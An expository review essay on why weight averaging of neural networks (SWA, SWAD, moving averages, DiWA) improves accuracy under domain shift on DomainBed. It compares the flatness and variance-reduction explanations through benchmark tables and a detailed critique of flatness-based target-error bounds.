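# Flatness or variance reduction: why weight averaging helps under domain shift

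## Weight averaging under domain shift and the gain to be explained

Weight averaging combines several trained neural networks with the same architecture into one network by taking the mean of each weight. The averaged networks, called members, can come from separate training runs or be checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments of one run. A network's output depends on its weights in a highly nonlinear way, so there is no general reason for the mean of several good sets of weights to be good. It usually is when the members started from the same pretrained network and did not move far from it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging networks in weight space, of which plain averaging is the simplest form, as now a mainstream part of language-model development.

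Weight averaging also raises accuracy in image classification under domain shift, and researchers disagree about why. A domain here is a distribution of inputs and labels. A network is trained on one or more source domains and then used on a target domain that contributed no training data, as when a hospital uses a diagnostic system trained on another hospital's scans. The standard training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the source data and minimizes the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i,\theta),y_i)$ over the weights $\theta$. The goal, however, is a low target error, which is the expected value of the same loss on a fresh example from the target domain.

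### DomainBed and its datasets

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* because earlier papers had compared methods with different architectures, data splits and tuning rules. One of its datasets, PACS, shows the same seven classes as photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. To score a method with sketches as the target, the experimenter pools the other three domains, training on 80% of each and keeping 20% for validation. She trains a network with each of 20 random hyperparameter settings and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the validation images, none of which is a sketch. She then measures its accuracy on sketches. She repeats this with each of the other domains as the target and averages the four results, then runs the whole procedure three times with fresh random choices.

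The rule for choosing the model matters a good deal. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing on the target domain, which would be cheating in any real application, ERM gained about two points. They trained 45,900 networks and found that, when models were chosen without the target domain, none of eight specialized methods beat ERM by more than a point on average.

DomainBed includes seven datasets, two of them synthetic variants of the MNIST handwritten digits. The work on weight averaging reports results on the other five. Their sizes, given below, are from *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021).

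| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four older photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product shots, real-world photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife pictures from four camera locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | six visual styles | 586,575 | 345 |

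Source and target domains can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a network trained on photos and paintings of horses is tested on pencil sketches of horses. Under correlation shift, the relation itself changes. The usual example is Colored MNIST, one of the two synthetic datasets, where the digits' colour is correlated with the label in the source domains and the correlation reverses at test time, so a network that has learned to rely on colour predicts the wrong label. ERM scored 52.0% on it in DomainBed, barely above the 50% expected by chance on a two-class task. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) calls covariate shift "diversity shift" and cites earlier measurements in which it dominates in all five datasets of the table.

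### Ways of combining networks

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, for ordinary image classification without domain shift. They first train a network as usual for all or about three quarters of the training budget. They then continue with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) that is either constant or cyclical, falling within each short cycle and jumping back up at the start of the next. The high rate keeps the weights moving around a region of good solutions instead of settling at one point. They save a checkpoint after every epoch (pass through the data) if the rate is constant, or at the end of each cycle, where the rate is lowest, if it is cyclical. They add each checkpoint to a running mean, so they store only one extra copy of the weights. Finally,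 they make one more pass over the training data to recompute the batch-normalization statistics, the means and variances used to rescale the network's internal activations, because the network has not yet processed any data with the averaged weights.

The uniform moving average of Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, does away with the special learning-rate schedule. Training starts from a pretrained network, and from an early step $t_0$ onward the average takes in the weights after every update:

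$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{t'=t_0}^{t}\theta_{t'}.$$

Arpit and colleagues found that $t_0$ can be close to the start of training, and Ramé and colleagues start averaging at batch 100 in their runs of the method. The experimenter validates the averaged network $\hat\theta_t$ and keeps the version that scores best, without having to tune the averaging.

SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) also averages the weights after every update, but only within a limited window of training. Cha and colleagues found that networks start to overfit within a few epochs on small datasets such as PACS, and they wanted to keep the overfitted weights out of the mean. They set the window using validation loss on the source domains. It opens at the first point after which the loss fails to improve for three readings, and closes once the loss stays above 1.3 times its opening value (1.2 for VLCS)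 for six readings. They chose these settings on validation data. The final network is the plain mean of the weights inside the window.

SWA, the moving average and SWAD average within a single run, whereas diverse weight averaging (DiWA), the method of Ramé and colleagues, averages across runs. It fine-tunes 20 copies of one pretrained network, each with its own learning rate, weight decay, dropout probability, batch order and data augmentation, and keeps the epoch with the best validation accuracy from each run. The uniform variant averages all 20 networks. The greedy variant ranks them by validation accuracy and adds each in turn only if the accuracy of the average does not fall. Wortsman and colleagues use much the same rule in "model soups", which also average across runs. A larger version of DiWA repeats the 20 runs on three different splits of the source data. It averages all 60 networks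 uniformly, because the greedy rule needs a validation set that no run has trained on. The runs need to share a starting point and use moderate hyperparameter ranges. When Ramé and colleagues gave them different initial classifiers or extreme hyperparameters, the average could score below the individual networks in it.

The pretrained network has no classifier for the new classes, so DiWA needs a new last layer. Ramé and colleagues initialize this layer at random or, in a variant with a better starting point, with a linear probe, which means training the layer alone on top of the frozen network. They then fine-tune the whole network.

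A prediction ensemble runs every member on the input and averages their outputs, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m f(x,\theta_m)$, before choosing a class. The members can be quite different from each other because the ensemble doesn't average their weights, but running $M$ members takes $M$ times as much compute as running one. Running a weight average takes the same compute as running one network, however many members went into it.

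### How large the gain is

The figures that started the debate date from 2021 and 2022. All use ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. Each is the mean accuracy in percent over the five datasets, with every choice made using source validation data. The usual baseline is 63.3, the DomainBed figure for ERM that both Cha and colleagues and Ramé and colleagues quote. The figures in the 2020 DomainBed preprint average 63.8. Each group also ran ERM itself, and the last two columns of the table give the gain over the quoted baseline and over the group's own ERM result.

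| Method | Accuracy | Own ERM | Gain over 63.3 | Gain over own ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA, constant learning rate | 65.6 | 64.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| SWAD | 66.9 | 64.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Moving average | 66.5 | 64.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Prediction ensemble, 6 members | 66.8 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| DiWA, 60 runs, random last layer | 67.1 | 64.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| DiWA, 60 runs, linear probe | 68.0 | 65.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

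The SWA and SWAD rows come from Cha and colleagues, the moving average and ensemble rows from Arpit and colleagues, and the DiWA rows from Ramé and colleagues.

The headline gains shrink when the baseline comes from the same lab as the method. On DomainNet, Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps because they judged the benchmark's 5,000 too few for so large a dataset, and the longer training alone raised ERM from 40.9 to 44.0. SWAD's 46.5 is therefore 5.6 points above the quoted baseline but only 2.5 above a network trained for as long. DiWA's best result of 68.0 is 4.7 points above the 63.3 baseline, but nearly half of that gain comes from using a better baseline. The linear probe adds a full point to ERM without any averaging.

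The remaining gain, about two and a half points for most methods, is still larger than that of any specialized method in DomainBed. It is also fairly even across datasets, with SWAD improving on its own ERM baseline by between 1.8 points (VLCS) and 3.9 points (PACS). The moving average, SWAD and the six-member ensemble differ by only a few tenths of a point, about the size of the reported standard errors on single datasets, so it would be unwise to rank them on that gap. DiWA also uses every run of the hyperparameter search where ERM keeps one, although a single run already yields most of the gain.

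Arpit and colleagues reported three further results that an explanation should account for. First, averaging makes model selection more reliable. Within a single training run on TerraIncognita, the rank correlation between source validation accuracy and target accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.30 for the ordinary network, depending on the target location, and between 0.52 and 0.90 for the moving average. Second, the moving average's gain over ERM was larger with backbones pretrained on more data. It was 2.5 points with the standard ResNet-50, 3.9 with a network of similar size pretrained on a billion images, and 5.0 with a larger network pretrained on 3.6 billion. Third, averaging helps even without domain shift. When they mixed all the domains of a dataset and split the images at random, averaging raised accuracy from 94.4 to 96.8 on PACS and from 77.1 to 83.6 on OfficeHome.

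### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

These numbers have held up well with ResNet-50. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, compared ten optimizers on the same five datasets. Adam, the usual choice for plain ERM, averaged 63.3. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains directly for low loss in a neighbourhood of the weights, averaged 64.1. Their own optimizer averaged 66.9, the same as SWAD in 2021. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, re-ran ERM and twelve other methods under one protocol on all of these datasets except DomainNet. ERM averaged 68.7, only two of the twelve did better, and their best method with this backbone reached 69.5. SWAD's figures for those four datasets average about 72, though they come from different runs.

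Higher scores now come mostly from better backbones; Chen and Seghouane reach 77.2 on the four datasets with a newer architecture. Backbone differences also make absolute numbers hard to compare across papers. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 62.2 for ERM on PACS using DomainBed with a frozen backbone, while a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 gets about 85.

There are also doubts about the datasets. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured the distances between domains in standard benchmarks and found the domains poorly separated. It suggests that the tests have become too easy for large pretrained models such as CLIP, possibly because similar images were in the pretraining data. This concern applies less to the ResNet-50 results, whose models were pretrained only on ImageNet. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) points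 to newer benchmarks, including WILDS, which has ten real-world datasets with satellite and tissue images among them, and NICO++, whose measurements showed that the older datasets span only a narrow range of shifts.

### Flatness and diversity

The rival explanations rely on two measurable properties, flatness and member diversity. Flatness is how little the loss rises when a single network's weights move. Cha and colleagues measure it at a radius $\gamma$ as the mean of $\mathcal{E}(\theta')-\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ over random points $\theta'$ at distance $\gamma$ from the trained weights $\theta$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the loss, so a smaller value means a flatter region. Member diversity is how far the networks in a set err on different inputs. Ramé and colleagues measure it by dividing the number of different errors by the number of simultaneous errors on the test data for each pair of networks,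 then averaging over the pairs.

In 2018, Izmailov and colleagues described SWA both as a way to find wider optima and as a low-compute approximation to an ensemble. Later work on domain shift developed these two interpretations separately.

Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to flatness. In their account, ERM tends to stop near the edge of a low-loss region, and averaging moves the weights toward its centre. A domain shift displaces the loss surface, and a network's loss rises less if it lies in a flat region. A bound on target error formalizes this link.

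Arpit and colleagues proposed that weight averaging helps by reducing variance. On this view, the averaged network behaves approximately like an ensemble that averages its members' predictions, so errors that differ between members partly cancel. The gain should then be largest where training runs vary most in their predictions on the target domain. Ramé and colleagues worked out this explanation in detail, decomposing the expected error into bias, variance, covariance and locality to identify the conditions under which averaging should help.

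## The flatness bound on target error

The flatness account starts from an observation about ordinary image classification. Izmailov and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They took the first, middle and last points of the run's averaging phase and plotted the training loss and test error across the plane through them in weight space. The two surfaces had nearly the same shape, but one was shifted slightly relative to the other. The individual checkpoints lay near the edge of the low-loss region, where a small shift can leave a network on a steep slope. Their average lay further inside, with a slightly higher training loss than ordinary training reaches and a considerably lower test error.

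Suppose the training loss is a parabola with curvature (second derivative) $h$, and the test loss is the same parabola shifted by a distance $s$. A network at the training minimum then has a test loss $\frac12 hs^2$ above its training loss. With a shift of 0.1, this gap is 0.2 for a curvature of 40 and 0.02 for a curvature of 4. Doubling the shift quadruples both gaps, so the advantage of the flatter minimum grows from 0.18 to 0.72.

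The training and test surfaces that Izmailov and colleagues plotted differed only because the training and test images were different samples from one distribution. Cha and colleagues reasoned that a domain shift changes the surface much more, and conjectured that flat minima therefore help more under domain shift than without it. They drew the same kind of plot for PACS, taking each of the four domains in turn as the target. The ERM checkpoints lay at the edge of the flat region of the training loss, and their average lay near the centre of both the training and target surfaces. These plots show only two of the 23 million dimensions of weight space, so Cha and colleagues also gave two theorems.

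### Robust empirical loss

Both theorems replace the training loss at a point with the highest training loss in the neighbourhood of that point. Write $\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta)$ for the average loss of the weights $\theta$ on the pooled source data. The robust empirical loss at radius $\gamma$ is

$$\hat{\mathcal E}_D^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta+\Delta),$$

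where $\|\Delta\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation $\Delta$. This quantity fits the picture of a sliding surface exactly. If the target loss really were a copy of the training loss displaced by at most $\gamma$, the target loss at $\theta$ would equal the training loss at some point within $\gamma$ of $\theta$, and so could not exceed the robust empirical loss.

If one minimum has training loss 0.05 and curvature 40, and another has training loss 0.10 and curvature 4, ERM selects the first, sharper one. At a radius of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.2 around the sharp minimum and by 0.02 around the flat one. The robust losses are then 0.25 and 0.12, so minimizing the robust loss selects the flat minimum. At radii below about 0.053, the sharp minimum has the lower robust loss too, and the theorems do not specify the right radius for a given shift.

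In many dimensions the curvature differs by direction, and the robust loss depends on the direction of greatest curvature. To second order the rise is $\frac12 h_{\max}\gamma^2$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In their experiments, Cha and colleagues instead measured the average rise over random directions, which can be far smaller. If the loss of a network with 23 million weights curved in a single direction, with curvature 40, the worst-case rise at radius 0.1 would be 0.2, while the average rise would be about one hundred-millionth. They chose the average because random samples give an unbiased estimate of it but not of the maximum. Their measurements therefore support the claim that weight averaging finds flatter regions, but they did not measure the robust loss used in the theorems.

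### The two theorems

The setting has $I$ source domains $D_1,\dots,D_I$ with $n$ training examples each, $m=nI$ in total, and a target domain $T$. The loss lies between 0 and 1. The weights come from a set $\Theta$ with $d$ dimensions and a finite diameter, and the proof covers this set with

$$N=\left\lceil\left(\frac{\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)}{\gamma}\right)^{d}\right\rceil$$

small balls $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_N$. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, any weights $\theta$ satisfy

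$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)<\hat{\mathcal E}_D^{\gamma}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+\max_{k}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The left-hand side is the target error, and the right-hand side begins with the robust empirical loss. The divergence term measures how far the source domains are from the target. Each divergence, $\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)=2\sup_A|P_{D_i}(A)-P_T(A)|$, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that $D_i$ and $T$ give to the same set of inputs $A$. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never produce the same input. The square root is the confidence term, which allows for having only $m$ examples. It depends on $v_k$, the VC dimension of the networks in the ball $\Theta_k$. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that those networks can label in every possible way.

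Theorem 2 concerns one particular set of weights, the minimizer $\hat\theta^{\gamma}$ of the robust empirical loss, and compares it with the best weights for the target domain:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal E_T(\hat\theta^{\gamma})-\min_{\theta'}\mathcal E_T(\theta')\le{}&\hat{\mathcal E}_D^{\gamma}(\hat\theta^{\gamma})-\min_{\theta''}\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta'')+\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)\\&+C_{\text{balls}}+C_{\text{whole}}.\end{aligned}$$

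The left-hand side is the extra target error from training without target data. The first difference on the right is the lowest robust loss minus the lowest plain loss, which is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 for the pair of minima above. It is zero if some set of weights achieves the lowest training loss throughout its neighbourhood. The divergence counts twice as much as in Theorem 1 because the proof uses it twice to compare source and target error, once for the robust minimizer and once for the best target weights. The last two terms account for the finite sample. $C_{\text{balls}}$ is the confidence term of Theorem 1 with $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$. $C_{\text{whole}}$ has the same form but treats the whole set $\Theta$ as a single ball, so 1 replaces $N$, and $v$, the VC dimension of $\Theta$, replaces $v_k$.

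Averaging appears in neither theorem. Theorem 1 holds for any weights, and Theorem 2 holds for the exact minimizer of the robust loss, which no method in the debate computes. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that SWAD is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find flat minima. If the training loss is convex over the members and their neighbourhoods, the robust loss is a maximum of convex functions and therefore also convex, so the averaged weights have a robust loss no higher than the mean of the members' robust losses. This links averaging to the bound only partially, because the averaged weights could still have a higher robust loss than the best member, and the loss of a deep network is not convex in general.

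### How the proof works

The proof of Theorem 1 goes from the target domain to the source domains, and then from the source domains to the training sample.

Cha and colleagues base the move from target to source on the theory of domain adaptation of Ben-David and colleagues (2010). For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss equals the integral over $t$, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds $t$. For each $t$, "the loss exceeds $t$" picks out a set of inputs, and the probabilities of this set under source and target differ by at most half the divergence. The expected losses therefore differ by at most that amount too:

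$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)\le\mathcal E_D(\theta)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Div}(D,T),$$

where $\mathcal E_D$ is the expected loss on the mixture $D$ of the source domains. The divergence from the mixture to the target is at most the mean of the separate divergences, which gives the sum in the theorem.

This step works only if an input has the same correct label in every domain. Otherwise the loss at a given input would change between source and target, and comparing the probabilities of inputs would not be enough. Cha and colleagues assume a single labelling function for simplicity, and note that dropping this assumption adds a term for the difference between labelling functions, as in the older theory. The theorem as stated therefore covers only covariate shift. The extra term would not contain the radius $\gamma$, so it would give flatness no role in correlation shift.

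To get from the expected source loss to the training sample, the proof uses the cover. Each ball has radius $\gamma/2$, so any two points in it lie within $\gamma$ of each other. In each ball, pick the weights $\theta_k$ with the highest expected source loss. A standard VC argument limits how far the training loss can fall below the expected loss in one ball, and adding up the failure probabilities of all $N$ balls (a union bound) makes the limit, call it $\epsilon$, hold in every ball at once. Now take any weights $\theta$, lying say in ball $k$. Then

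$$\mathcal E_D(\theta)\le\mathcal E_D(\theta_k)\le\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta_k)+\epsilon\le\hat{\mathcal E}_D^{\gamma}(\theta)+\epsilon.$$

The left inequality holds because $\theta_k$ is the worst point in the ball, the middle one follows from the VC argument, and the right one holds because $\theta_k$ lies within $\gamma$ of $\theta$. With the robust loss, it is enough to check one point per ball instead of every point.

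The argument does not need VC dimensions. The points $\theta_k$ depend on the expected loss and not on the training sample, so an elementary concentration inequality at each point would suffice. The confidence term would become $\sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/2m}$. The number of balls would remain the main difficulty.

### The size of the bound

Because $N$ is a ratio raised to the power $d$, its logarithm is $d\ln(\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)/\gamma)$, which grows in proportion to the number of weights. A ResNet-50 has about 23 million. Suppose that the weight space is only ten times as wide as the neighbourhood and that there are 8,000 training images, more than any three PACS domains provide after the validation split. Then $\ln N$ is about 53 million. Leaving out the VC dimensions, the confidence term is

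$$\sqrt{\frac{23{,}000{,}000\times\ln 10}{8{,}000}}\approx 81.$$

The loss cannot exceed 1, so the inequality holds for every network, trained or not. The version without VC dimensions gives about 58. Even a training set as large as all of DomainNet, 586,575 images, gives 9.5, and the term falls to 1 only at about 53 million images. The count of balls also favors the theorem, because balls cannot tile a space without overlapping, so covering a ball-shaped $\Theta$ takes more than $N$ of them.

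Increasing the radius does not make the bound informative. With 8,000 images, the confidence term drops to 1 only when the neighbourhood's radius is within 0.04% of the diameter of the entire weight space. At that radius, the robust loss would be close to the worst training loss of any network in the space, whether the minimum is sharp or flat.

More data would not reduce the divergence term. Pencil sketches are easy to tell from photographs, so there is a set of images, roughly "all photographs", that has probability near 1 in one domain and near 0 in the other. The divergence between these domains is therefore close to its maximum of 2. With sketches as the target and three source domains that are easy to distinguish from sketches, the divergence term alone is about 1, which is already the largest possible loss.

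Loose bounds are normal for deep networks, and the looseness here comes more from the covering argument than from flatness. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a flatness bound without a cover. It starts from a known result that limits the gap between training and test loss by the mutual information between the final weights and the training set, which measures how much the weights reveal about the particular training examples. For stochastic gradient descent this can be infinite, so the proof adds imaginary noise to the weights, which hides information but raises the loss. Noise along flat directions raises the loss very little, so the bound is small when independent training runs differ mostly along those directions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the bound exceeded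 the measured gap by only a few percent and tracked it as the batch size changed, unlike an earlier bound of the same family. A flatness bound can therefore be numerically meaningful, but this one has no target domain and applies to single networks, not averages.

### Whether a smaller bound means a smaller error

A bound that is too large to be informative about any network could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. In Theorem 1, the divergence and confidence terms are identical for two networks trained on the same data, so their bounds differ by exactly the difference in robust loss. For the two minima above, the flat one's bound is smaller by 0.13.

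A smaller bound does not make a network's target error smaller. A network with an upper bound of 0.40 can have an error of 0.30 while one with a bound of 0.50 has an error of 0.10. Concluding that the network with the smaller bound is better requires knowing that both bounds are about equally loose, which the proof does not show. With both bounds above 80, a difference of 0.13 between them carries no information about error. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can also change its sharpness without changing any predictions.

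Theorem 1 also does not improve on the ordinary bound. Without the cover, the same argument gives

$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)\le\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+\sqrt{\frac{v\ln(m/v)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

with the plain training loss. The robust loss is never below the plain loss, because $\Delta=0$ is one of the perturbations in the maximum. Any advantage of Theorem 1 would have to come from the confidence term, where it replaces the VC dimension of the whole space with that of a small ball and pays for this with $\ln N$. Cha and colleagues do not show that the exchange is favourable, and for a large network the payment is tens of millions. The ordinary bound is no use for a ResNet-50 either, since a network that size can fit almost any labelling of 8,000 images. But its failure does not count in favour of the flatness version.

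Cha and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw. As the radius shrinks to zero, the robust loss becomes the plain loss, but the confidence term goes to infinity, when one would expect it to approach that of ERM. This happens because covering the space with smaller balls takes more of them. In the example above, a radius ten times smaller raises the term from 81 to 115. They attribute this to the loose union bound, say it is not a drawback of minimizing the robust loss, and note that the theory behind SAM behaves the same way. This is a fair defence of the method, since a crude proof technique is not evidence about whether flat minima generalize. But it also means that the theorem provides little evidence that they do, so the case for flatness has to rest on the measurements.

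### Flatness and divergence as separate terms

Ramé and colleagues raised an objection that would hold even if every term in the bound were tighter. Theorem 1 adds a robust loss, computed only from source data, to a divergence that does not depend on the weights. Moving to a flatter minimum therefore lowers the bound by the same amount whether the target domain is a fresh sample of the source images or a collection of sketches. An explanation of why averaging helps so much under domain shift should include an effect of averaging that grows with the shift.

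The objection is correct about the theorem, and it matters because Cha and colleagues had conjectured that flat minima have a larger advantage under domain shift, which the theorem does not show. In the sliding parabola, the flat minimum's advantage does grow with the square of the displacement. The proof loses this property because it never assumes that a domain shift slides the loss surface. It converts the shift into a difference between input distributions, which does not depend on the weights.

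Flatness could still help by different amounts with and without a shift. The sum of two terms is only an upper bound on the error, and the error itself could depend on an interaction between flatness and shift. The objection shows only that Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect such an interaction. Arpit and colleagues also measured gains from averaging on randomly split data, where there is no shift, so it is not unreasonable to treat the two cases the same.

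Because the bound separates sharpness from divergence, Cha and colleagues suggest that one method could reduce the first while another reduces the second. To test this, they combined SWAD with CORAL, a method that makes the source domains' internal features statistically similar. On the five-dataset average, CORAL scored 64.5, SWAD 66.9 and the combination 67.3. The 0.4-point gain over SWAD is small, and the theorem does not explain it, because its divergence term compares distributions of input images, which no training method can change.

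### Later bounds that link flatness to the shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, criticized Cha and colleagues for ending with a union bound on an older result, and tried to connect the two quantities directly. They divide the space of labelled inputs into $K$ cells. A trained network is $(K,\epsilon)$-robust if, in any cell that contains a training example, the loss at every other point differs from the loss at that example by at most $\epsilon$. With a loss of at most $M$ and $n$ training examples, the target error satisfies

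$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)\le\hat{\mathcal E}_S(\theta)+M\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{n_i(S)}{n}-\frac{n_i(T)}{n}\right|+2\epsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n_i(S)$ and $n_i(T)$ count how many of $n$ source and $n$ target examples fall into cell $i$. A shift that only moves examples around within their cells leaves the sum at zero. Photographs taken an hour apart, for instance, could fill the same cells in the same proportions, although as distributions over exact pixel values they might not overlap at all.

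A second theorem relates $\epsilon$ to sharpness for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training changes only the output weights $w$. In this setting, $\epsilon$ is at most a constant times the sharpness plus another constant, where both constants depend on the size of the cells and the smoothness of the loss. Sharpness here is $\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the squared length of the weight vector times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

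For a fixed set of cells, the old objection still applies, because a flatter network lowers $2\epsilon$ by the same amount for every target. When the cells can vary, a network with small loss changes can use larger cells at the same $\epsilon$, and larger cells hide more of the shift. Flatness then reduces the shift's own contribution to the bound, and the reduction is greater when there is more shift to hide. This is an advance on Theorem 1, though no proof exists for ResNet-50.

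The confidence term is also smaller, because it no longer contains the number of weights, but it is still too large. In Zou and colleagues' synthetic experiment, which used 500 training points and 1,000 cells, it is about five times the largest possible loss. With 8,000 images, it would fall below the largest possible loss only if fewer than about 640 cells covered the whole space of labelled images.

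Zou and colleagues' experiments support a link between their measure of sharpness, $\kappa$, and target error, but they only partly support the link that matters for the averaging debate. In the first experiment, they trained a linear regression with a penalty $\beta$ on large weights, then created a correlation shift by rotating the true relation step by step. Stronger penalties gave lower target loss and lower $\kappa$. But in this model $\kappa$ is $\|\hat\theta\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X/n+\beta I)$, where $X$ is the matrix of inputs. The curvature itself rises with $\beta$, and $\kappa$ falls only because the weights get smaller. By the robust-loss measure of Cha and colleagues, a stronger penalty does not make the minimum flatter. The second experiment used a small network on RotatedMNIST, where each domain contains digits rotated by a different angle. They trained it with ERM, SWAD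 and two other methods, using six random seeds for each, and found higher target accuracy at flatter solutions. However, SWAD was only one of the four methods, and the theory applies to any trained network and does not address averaging specifically.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) studies data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and also does not address averaging. It starts by relating changes in the input to changes in the weights, which may be useful for the sliding-surface picture. Under its conditions, for each image $x$ and each small change $\delta$ to it, some change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta$ has the same effect on the output, $f(x+\delta,\theta)=f(x,\theta+\Delta)$. Yoo and Yoon argue from this that an augmentation which produces images everywhere in a small ball around the original leads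 to flatter minima.

However, this relation does not turn a domain shift into a slide of the loss surface, because a slide needs one $\Delta$ for all images and the matching $\Delta$ may be different for each. The robust empirical loss also perturbs the weights once for the whole dataset, so it can be low even when the separate perturbations that match each image's change produce a high average loss. To get from flatness to target error, Yoo and Yoon reuse the cover of Cha and colleagues. The resulting bound depends on the number of weights in the same way, and the divergence is again a separate term.

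They compared five augmentations with plain ERM. Results on artificially corrupted images mostly fit the theory. On CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar damage, AugMix, which mixes several mildly altered copies of an image, halved the corruption error from 30.5 to 15.2. On domain shift the results were mixed:

| Augmentation | PACS accuracy | OfficeHome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 79.8 | 68.2 |
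| AugMix | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAugment | 64.4 | 44.7 |
| Style augmentation | 83.7 | 64.5 |

Only AugMix improved results on both datasets. Style augmentation, which repaints images in other artistic styles, had the best result on PACS, although it produced almost no images close to the originals. On CIFAR, it gave sharper minima than ERM by two of the three measures that Yoo and Yoon used. Its success on PACS may be because restyled photographs resemble paintings and cartoons, which brings the training data closer to the target. That benefit would come from better coverage, not flatness. Yoo and Yoon's theory concerns small changes around each image, and the change from a photograph to a sketch is not small.

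Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, took a different route that does without a worst-case divergence. They treat domains as random draws from a larger population of domains. Let $R(\theta)$ be the loss averaged over that population, $\theta^*$ its minimizer, and $\hat\theta$ the minimizer of the average loss over $K$ source domains. They also add random noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight, to represent for example the randomness of optimization. The expected excess loss is then

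$$\mathbb E\,[R(\hat\theta+\xi)]-R(\theta^*)=\frac{1}{2K}\mathrm{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\bar H)+O(K^{-3/2})+O(\sigma^3).$$

$\bar H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\theta^*$. $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance of the domains' gradients there, which is large when different domains pull the weights in different directions. Ballas and Diou call the part with $\Sigma_g$ the alignment term and the part with $\sigma^2$ the curvature term. A flat minimum makes the curvature term small but the alignment term large, because the alignment term contains the inverse Hessian.

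One weight is enough to see why. Give domain $e$ the loss $\frac12h\theta^2+b_e\theta$, where the slopes $b_e$ average zero and have standard deviation $q$ across domains. The alignment term is $q^2/(2Kh)$ and the curvature term is $\sigma^2h/2$. With three source domains, noise of 0.1 and the two curvatures used above, the results are:

| Curvature | Disagreement $q$ | Alignment term | Curvature term | Total |
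|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.020 | 0.687 |

The flat minimum is better when the domains nearly agree and much worse when they do not.

In the example, each domain's loss surface is an exact displaced copy of the average surface, with its minimum at $-b_e/h$. For a slope of 1, the minimum moves by 0.025 at curvature 40 and by 0.25 at curvature 4, and the resulting losses are 0.0125 and 0.125 above each domain's own minimum. The flat surface has the higher loss because its minimum moves ten times as far. The argument of Izmailov and colleagues favors flat minima only because it assumes that sharp and flat surfaces move by the same distance. If a change of domain instead adds a fixed slope to the loss, sharp minima have the advantage. Which assumption is closer to the truth for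 a fine-tuned ResNet-50 is an empirical question that a proof starting from either one cannot settle.

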